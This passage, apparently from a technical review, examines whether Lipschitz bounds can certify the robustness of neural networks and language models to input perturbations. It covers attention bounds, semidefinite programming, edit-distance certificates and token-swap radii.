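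| "Modula" baseline | none | 1,464 |
| Speedrun baseline | none | 148,480 |

The soft-cap model has larger activations than the model whose bound is 154 orders of magnitude higher. (In their discussion, Newhouse and colleagues give a range of 50 to 110 for their models, which doesn't match their own table.)

The speedrun baseline is also a poor comparison. It uses the squared ReLU, which turns an input of 385 into an activation of about 148,000. Its normalization layers can then shrink large vectors before the next block. Some of the thousandfold gap may therefore come from the activation function and have little to do with sensitivity.

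Finally, the 393,000 tokens were ordinary text and would fill only 384 prompts of 1,024 tokens. A prompt optimized to produce large activations could behave quite differently.

The limit on output size gives a stronger reason to dismiss 10²⁶⁴ as an estimate of real sensitivity. With every weight norm at 16 and a logit scale of 8, the formulas cap the RMS norm of the logits at about 10²². Two outputs can differ by at most about twice that, so a slope of 10²⁶⁴ could last only over an input distance of roughly 10⁻²⁴². Different numbers in the usual 32-bit format are always at least about 10⁻⁴⁵ apart, so between any two inputs stored in that format, the output can change by at most about 10⁷⁰ times the input distance. This bound is still too large to be useful, but it is nearly 200 orders of magnitude below the published one.

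### An attack on two image networks

The paper's only direct robustness test used the two CIFAR-10 MLPs with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, which both reached about 45% accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained both for 20 epochs, the first with Muon and the soft cap at a limit of 3, and the second with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1.

They then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, allowing changes of increasing Euclidean length. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the changes grew, and fooling it took larger changes. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined slowly, while the other network's dropped sharply.

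This result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of networks that differ in optimizer as well as weight constraint. Newhouse and colleagues don't name the attack they used, and a stronger one might change the size of the gap.

The test doesn't show how tight either bound is, because it includes no certified radii to compare with the attacks. The bounds are in RMS terms, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers while the output has 10, so multiplying by √(10/3,072) converts them to L2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435. An image with a margin of 1 would then have a certified radius of 0.8 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second. With the actual margins, certified accuracy could be plotted beside accuracy under attack, and the gap between the curves would show how much the certificates could still improve.

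There was no such attack on the Shakespeare or web-text models, and it would be a mistake to carry the result over to them, because the bound for a three-matrix MLP is a product of three norms and doesn't have to account for attention or growth in token vectors.

### Local bounds that use the attention weights

For attention, the most promising way to tighten a bound is to use the weights that softmax actually produces. Earlier bounds, including the one by Castin and colleagues, depend only on the size of the tokens and of the weight matrices. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the local slope of one attention head is at most

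‖V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · m )

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the same norms as in the formula of Castin and colleagues, X is the matrix of input tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights and m is the steepest slope of softmax for any token in the sequence.

The factor m accounts for the difference. If a token's largest attention weight is p₁ and its second largest is p₂, the slope of softmax for that token is at most p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 0.001 for 1,000 equal weights, at most 0.02 when one token has 99% of the weight, and 0.5 when two tokens share the weight equally. Attention is therefore least sensitive when its weights are spread over many tokens or concentrated on one, and most sensitive when they are split evenly between two.

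Yudin and colleagues found that this estimate of softmax's slope was on average 3.5% too high in ViT-L, a large vision transformer. The simpler estimate 2 · p₁ · (1 − p₁), which Nair used, was 85% too high. They also report that their bound for a whole attention head is tighter than earlier ones on vision models, although in theory it can grow faster with the number of tokens.

The two-token example with t = 100 shows both the method's strength and its drawback. For two nearby inputs, the table compares the actual slope for the whole sequence with three bounds. The last column is a 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues that Luo and colleagues list in their review.

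| Input | Actual slope | Yudin | Castin | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 52,000 | 120,000 |
| x = 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 52,000 | 120,000 |

At x = 0.1 nearly all the weight is on the second token, so the local bound falls to 3.2 while the other bounds stay the same. But you can't use 3.2 in the formula to certify a radius of 0.1, because x = 0 lies within that distance and the slope there is 2,500. A certificate needs the largest value of the bound anywhere within the radius, which is harder to calculate than the bound at one point and must be recalculated for every new input. The method therefore doesn't give a global bound, so it can't certify an input from a single run of the model.

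Yudin and colleagues also turned the bound into a training penalty, JaSMin, that discourages steep softmax slopes. It reduced the slope of the whole network and improved results under attack on CIFAR and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. But the gradient that trains the queries and keys passes through the same softmax derivative, so pushing the penalty until a head has almost no sensitivity would also make that head learn very slowly.

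Most measurements on real language models so far cover single parts. Castin and colleagues measured attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, and Nair measured softmax in GPT-2 and Qwen3. The product of such measurements across layers is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the whole model's slope, because a layer may never receive the inputs at which it is steepest, and the directions that one layer stretches most may not line up with those the next layer stretches most.

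### Semidefinite programming

Another approach keeps the guarantee global and analyses the layers together instead of one at a time. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2019, for networks without attention. It uses the fact that when a ReLU neuron's input changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v · (u − v) is never negative.

To prove a bound K, you need to show that the squared change in the output is at most K² times the squared change in the input. The method multiplies each neuron's v · (u − v) by a positive weight and adds it to the output side. These terms can't be negative, so if the inequality still holds with them added, for every possible u and v, then K is a valid bound. Checking this only requires the eigenvalues of one matrix. A *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimization problem, finds the weights that allow the smallest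 K.

Consider a network whose first matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by ReLU and a matrix that does the reverse. The product rule gives 4. Let x be the change in one input coordinate:

- For the first coordinate, choose the weight 0.5. The output side is 0.25v² + 0.5v(2x − v), which falls short of x² by exactly (x − v/2)².
- For the second coordinate, choose the weight 8. The output side is 4v² + 8v(0.5x − v), which falls short of x² by exactly (x − 2v)².

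Squares are never negative, so K = 1 is a valid bound, and it is also the true constant. The method finds the exact value because it uses information about which neuron feeds which, and the spectral norms don't include that information.

The method scales poorly because its matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. A 12-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons in each MLP block has about 38 million neurons for a 1,024-token prompt, so a full matrix would have over 10¹⁵ entries. The argument also doesn't cover attention, because attention scores multiply two parts of the input together and so have no fixed range of slopes. Newhouse and colleagues cite the method of Fazlyab and colleagues as a way to tighten their bound, but leave it to future work.

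Verification tools check whether any input change within a chosen radius can flip a particular prediction. Exact answers take too long to compute, so recent tools solve a relaxed problem. According to Brau and colleagues, this takes less computation but is still too slow for systems that must respond in near real time.

### Certificates for vision transformers

Local analysis has produced some usable certificates for transformers with standard attention, even though standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, report non-vacuous certified L2 robustness, meaning certified radii large enough to be useful, for vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Both datasets contain small images and are much easier to certify than ImageNet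 or long text.

Still, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and the LipShiFT results are consistent with this.

Brau and colleagues also warn that a better estimate of the constant doesn't necessarily give larger certificates. Ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the inputs, and no analysis can certify a radius beyond the boundary. For the ResNet-56 photograph, even a perfect calculation could certify a radius of at most 0.07.

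## What does a bound guarantee when a token is changed?

The Lipschitz bounds enforced so far are so large that they guarantee almost nothing when someone replaces a token. They limit the effect of small, continuous changes to the embeddings, but people who use a language model can only change its input text. Each token has one fixed vector, so the smallest change they can make is to a whole token.

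### How far a swap moves the input

Newhouse and colleagues keep the embeddings of their 145-million-parameter model at an RMS norm of at most 1. If two tokens both have norm 1, the distance between them depends only on the angle between their vectors:

√(2 − 2c)

where c is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular, so swapping one token for an unrelated one moves the input by about 1.4. The most a swap can move it is 2. Even two quite similar tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, are 0.45 apart.

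### The certificate for a bound of 10

Newhouse and colleagues don't publish a certified radius for this model, but you can calculate one from its bound of 10 and the size of its vocabulary, which they don't state. The calculation below uses 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, because the speedrun builds on a reproduction of GPT-2.

1. Suppose the input moves by r in the max-over-tokens RMS norm. The logits then move by at most 10r in RMS norm.
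2. There are 50,257 logits, so in Euclidean length they move by at most √50,257 · 10r, or about 2,240r.
3. The gap between two logits changes by at most √2 times that, or about 3,170r.

The most likely token therefore can't change as long as r is below the margin divided by 3,170. A margin of 10 gives a radius of about 0.003, and swapping in an unrelated token is a move about 450 times larger than that. Even a margin of 10 is generous, since the model then assigns its top choice 22,000 times the probability of the runner-up. Two tokens would need a cosine similarity of about 0.999995 to fall within the radius.

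The radius covers some harmless changes. Rounding the embeddings to the standard 16-bit format changes each entry by at most about 0.05%, which moves the input by no more than 0.0005. But the radius is calculated from the published bound as it stands, and correcting that bound for multiple attention heads would make the radius three times smaller.

### A tighter version

Converting from RMS norm to Euclidean length gives a loose bound because it allows for the case where the whole change falls on two of the 50,257 logits. In the real model, each logit is the dot product of the final vector and that token's row of the output matrix, so the length of the row limits how fast the logit can change. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the longest row as a Lipschitz bound for every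 logit.

The same idea enlarges the radius for the 145-million-parameter model. Assume that its vectors have 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, and that the output matrix has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1. Its rows then have an average squared length of at most 1. If the two rows in question have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length 1.41. The logit scale of 8 accounts for most of the bound of 10, which leaves 1.25 for the rest of the network. The final vector then moves by at most 1.25 · √768 · r, or 34.6r, in Euclidean length, and the gap between the two logits changes by at most

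8 · 1.41 · 34.6r ≈ 392r

With a margin of 10, the radius is 0.026, which is eight times larger than before but still about 55 times too small to cover a swap to an unrelated token. The true row lengths may differ, and someone with the trained matrix could measure them.

The table shows the results for the other models, assuming that all embeddings have RMS norm at most 1.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Vocabulary | Radius at margin 3 | Radius at margin 10 |
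|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, limit 1 | 10 | 50,257 | 0.0009 | 0.003 |
| Web text, limit 1, using row lengths | 10 | 50,257 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Shakespeare, 60% accuracy | 2 | 65 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Shakespeare, lowest loss | 6.02 | 65 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Web text, limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 50,257 | 10⁻²⁶⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶ |

The Shakespeare model gets much larger radii, mainly because it chooses among only 65 characters. The smaller vocabulary contributes a factor of 28, while the model's Lipschitz bound is five times smaller than the web-text model's. A radius of 0.44 would cover a swap between two characters whose vectors have a cosine similarity above about 0.9, if the model has learned such similar vectors for any pair, but not a swap between unrelated characters. Using the row lengths may not help here, because 65 rows can all be perpendicular in a 256-dimensional space, and the general formula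 is then already exact.

For the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the certificate covers only the unchanged prompt, because no two different inputs stored as 32-bit numbers are within 10⁻²⁶⁶ of each other.

### Why this norm can't certify a swap

A smaller bound or a larger margin would not solve the problem, because replacing one token and replacing the whole prompt are changes of similar size in the max-over-tokens norm. If no embedding has norm above 1, any two prompts of the same length are at most 2 apart. A certificate with a radius of 2 would therefore require the model to predict the same next token for every prompt of that length.

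The limit is even lower in a network without bias terms, such as the Shakespeare model. Every prompt lies within a distance of 1 of the all-zero input. For that input, every query, key and value is zero, so every logit is zero and all the tokens tie. The certified radius therefore can't exceed 1, however confident the model is and however precisely its Lipschitz constant is calculated. Replacing a token with an unrelated one moves the input by 1.4, so the certificate can't cover that change.

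*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the same problem in interval bound propagation, a verification method that tracks the range of values each number in a network can take. If an attacker may replace any word in any position, the smallest set of ranges that contains all the possible inputs also contains every sentence of that length. Earlier work avoided this by letting the attacker replace each word with only a few synonyms.

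Plain Euclidean distance over the whole sequence does distinguish these cases. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound in this distance for a one-layer transformer. If the input changes by k token edits, the output changes by at most an amount proportional to the product of √k, the norm of the embedding matrix and a constant for the attention block. However, attention's own bound in Euclidean distance grows with the length of the prompt.

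Insertions and deletions cause a further problem because this type of bound compares two sequences position by position. Adding one word to turn "the cat sat" into "the black cat sat" changes the second position from "cat" to "black" and the third from "sat" to "cat". It also adds a fourth position, and the prediction now comes from there. Aligning the prompts at their ends instead shifts everything before the new word, and the new sequence is still one position longer. A bound for sequences of a fixed length doesn't apply to either comparison.

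### Counting edits instead of measuring vectors

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring distance between the texts themselves. They use the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Their method, LipsLev, gives a Lipschitz bound with respect to this distance for a simple text classifier. The classifier turns each character into a vector, applies convolutions (filters that slide along the text and process a few neighbouring characters at a time), sums the results over all positions and computes a score for each class.

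Inside the network, text is represented by vectors, so LipsLev needs a similar distance for sequences of vectors. The *ERP distance* lines up two sequences as well as possible and adds the distances between matched vectors to the lengths of the unmatched ones. When "cat" becomes "cart", the letters c, a and t still match, so the distance is the length of the vector for r.

Each part of the classifier then has a simple bound:

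- **Embeddings.** One edit costs at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- **Convolutions.** A filter that covers q characters sees each character from q positions, so the bound is the sum of the norms of the filter's q weight matrices.
- **Scores.** The gap between two classes changes by at most the norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

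The product of these, G, bounds how much one edit can change the margin. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that provably can't change the answer. During training, LipsLev divides each layer by its bound, so G is at most 1. A margin of 2.6 then certifies at least two edits.

This works because an edit affects only the few filter positions that include it. An insertion also shifts the rest of the text, but the classifier adds up the results over all positions, so the shift doesn't change the total.

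Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested classifiers with one convolutional layer on four datasets. The table shows the percentage of texts that the classifier labels correctly and, in the other columns, the percentage for which the label also stays correct under every possible edit. The exact figures come from trying every single edit. LipsLev allows a choice of vector norm, and the table uses Euclidean length for AG-News and the sum of absolute values for the other three datasets.

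| Dataset | No edits | One edit, exact | One edit, interval bounds | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.6 | 61.0 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 6.8 |

LipsLev's certificates are weak except on Fake-News, where the test used only 50 texts, but they are still the most practical evidence that a Lipschitz bound can guarantee something about edited text. Neither of the other methods could handle two edits. LipsLev was also much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per text on AG-News, while the others took about 30 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude, but their published timings show a speedup of about 900 to 165,000 times.

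Enforcing the bound also makes the classifiers much less accurate. In the SST-2 validation test with Euclidean length, an unconstrained classifier reached 87.2% accuracy, but its bound of 129 certified none of the sentences. The constrained classifier certified 7.2% of the sentences and reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

Longer texts were easier to certify. The AG-News texts that LipsLev certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those it didn't. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that editing one character is likely to change the meaning less in a long text.

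LipsLev doesn't extend to language models yet. Most of them use a tokenizer to group characters into tokens, and editing one character can change how a word is split, so the tokenizer would need a bound too. Transformers that read single characters skip the tokenizer but do poorly on character-level classification. Attention also has no known bound with respect to edits, and unlike a convolution, it lets one changed character affect every later position.

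### Guarantees for substitutions

A narrower guarantee could cover only swaps between tokens with nearly identical embeddings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive one in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* from a model's tolerance to random noise in its weights. Replacing a token produces the same vector as keeping the token and changing its entry in the embedding matrix. So a model that tolerates any small change to its weights should also tolerate swapping in a token with a similar embedding.

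To get a limit that holds in every direction, they use randomized smoothing on the weights instead of the input. Suppose that a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights scores p on a safety test, where 1 is perfect. After a swap that moves the embedding by a Euclidean distance D, the noisy model's expected score is at least approximately

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For several swaps, D is the square root of the sum of their squared distances.

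The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is estimated to score at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. By the formula, its score then stays above 0.5 as long as D is below about 0.004. Some pairs of tokens are close together, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, or certain punctuation marks, but only a small fraction of swaps have a negligible effect on the model's output.

Chen, Wei and colleagues call this analysis heuristic because it considers only the first layer and local changes. It doesn't cover attacks that change the number of tokens or where the text splits into tokens, such as random capitalization. Repeated tokens also complicate the analysis, because changing a token's entry in the embedding matrix changes every copy of it in the prompt.

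The same text can be split into different tokens, which can give the model a very different input. A tokenizer normally splits "revolution" in one standard way, but the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters inside words. Its accuracy was 94.0% with the standard split and 29.8 points lower with random ones. When an attacker chose the split, accuracy fell to 6.1%. Training on many random splits raised accuracy under attack to 69.6%. This training does not guarantee robustness, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

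### Should a language model be smooth at all?

The best objection to Lipschitz bounds for text is that a good language model's output should sometimes change sharply when one token changes. Adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the right answer, and changing one digit in a sum should change the result. A model guaranteed to give the same answer after any one-token change would get these cases wrong, so that guarantee would be undesirable even if someone could prove it.

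This conflict doesn't explain the poor accuracy of the model with a bound of 10. That bound allows one unrelated token to change the gap between two logits by up to about 4,500, far more than any sensible reaction requires. The conflict appears only when the bound is small enough to certify that a prediction survives a token swap. To protect a margin of 10 against a move of 1.4, the web-text model would need a bound of about 0.02. Since most prompts of the same length are about 1.4 apart in this norm, a confident prediction for one prompt would, with that bound, have to hold for nearly all of them.

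One response is to guarantee small output changes only for swaps that shouldn't matter, such as synonyms, spelling variants and typing errors. Some evidence suggests that models could satisfy this without getting worse. Balasundaram and colleagues took simple language models that predict each word from the one before it, and mixed the predictions for each word with those for its nearest neighbours in embedding space. This consistently lowered perplexity, so similar words seem to be followed by similar words, at least on average.

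Random token swaps are a poor guide to the worst case, so a guarantee would add to ordinary testing. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares random swaps with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose damaging swaps. In six models, HotFlip raised the loss and changed the outputs more than random swaps at the same positions, both with 5% and with 30% of the text changed. In the GPT models, synonym swaps changed the internal activations comparatively little.

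The hard part is deciding which token swaps should be harmless. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two paraphrases can differ in many tokens but mean the same thing, and that any measure of distance in meaning depends on the embedding model used. Embeddings don't reliably identify synonyms either. "Good" and "bad" are opposites, but their vectors can be close because the words appear in similar sentences. Synonyms also depend on context, since "big" and "large" mean the same in "a big house" but not in "big brother". People would need to check any list of permitted swaps, and a guarantee based on the list would be only as reliable as the list itself.

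Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite methods from 2020 and 2021 that verify a transformer's robustness to synonym swaps by tracking ranges of possible values through the network. These methods certify one input at a time, so they don't need a global Lipschitz bound, but they need a small set of allowed replacements.

Another reply is to leave most of the output free and protect one narrow property, such as whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The certificate would then have to cover only one score instead of 50,257 logits. But such a property can also depend on one word. For example, a model should explain how to kill a computer process but refuse to explain how to kill a person. A one-sided guarantee would be more sensible. It could ensure that no meaningless addition or change of spelling makes the model comply with a request it should refuse, while still allowing the model to react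 to real changes in the request. Chen, Wei and colleagues do something similar by applying their formula to the score of a safety detector, but their radius is too small to cover most changes of wording.

### When the model writes more than one token

Each certified radius calculated above for the web-text and Shakespeare models applies to a single next-token prediction. A model generates an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the prompt, so a guarantee for the whole answer has to hold at every step.

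Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, and someone changes the prompt by a small distance r. If the first prediction has enough margin, both versions of the prompt get the same new token. Adding that token to both keeps them r apart in the max-over-tokens norm. The answer therefore stays the same if every step has enough margin, so the least confident step determines the guarantee. If each step independently has a 99% chance of enough margin, all 200 steps of an answer have enough only about 13% of the time.

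If one token changes, the two inputs differ by a whole token from then on, so the bound gives no useful limit on how far the answers can diverge. The answers may still mean the same thing, for example if the changed token is a synonym, but a Lipschitz bound can't establish that.

Models usually sample each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. A guarantee therefore has to limit how much the probabilities change. A standard measure of this change is the *KL divergence*, the average extra loss from predicting with one set of probabilities when the tokens follow another. Balasundaram and colleagues prove that the divergence between two next-token predictions is at most 2L times the distance between the final vectors, where L is the Lipschitz bound of the logits. They add a term for real text, which doesn't follow such a model exactly.

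The divergences at each step add up over the answer, so a limit of 0.001 per step keeps the total over 200 tokens to at most 0.2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any particular kind of answer, such as a harmful one, can then change by at most about 32 percentage points.

The model with a bound of 10 can't provide even this weak guarantee. With output rows of length 1, moving the input by 0.003 gives a limit of about 1.7 per step. For a limit of 0.001 per step, the input could move by only about 0.000002.
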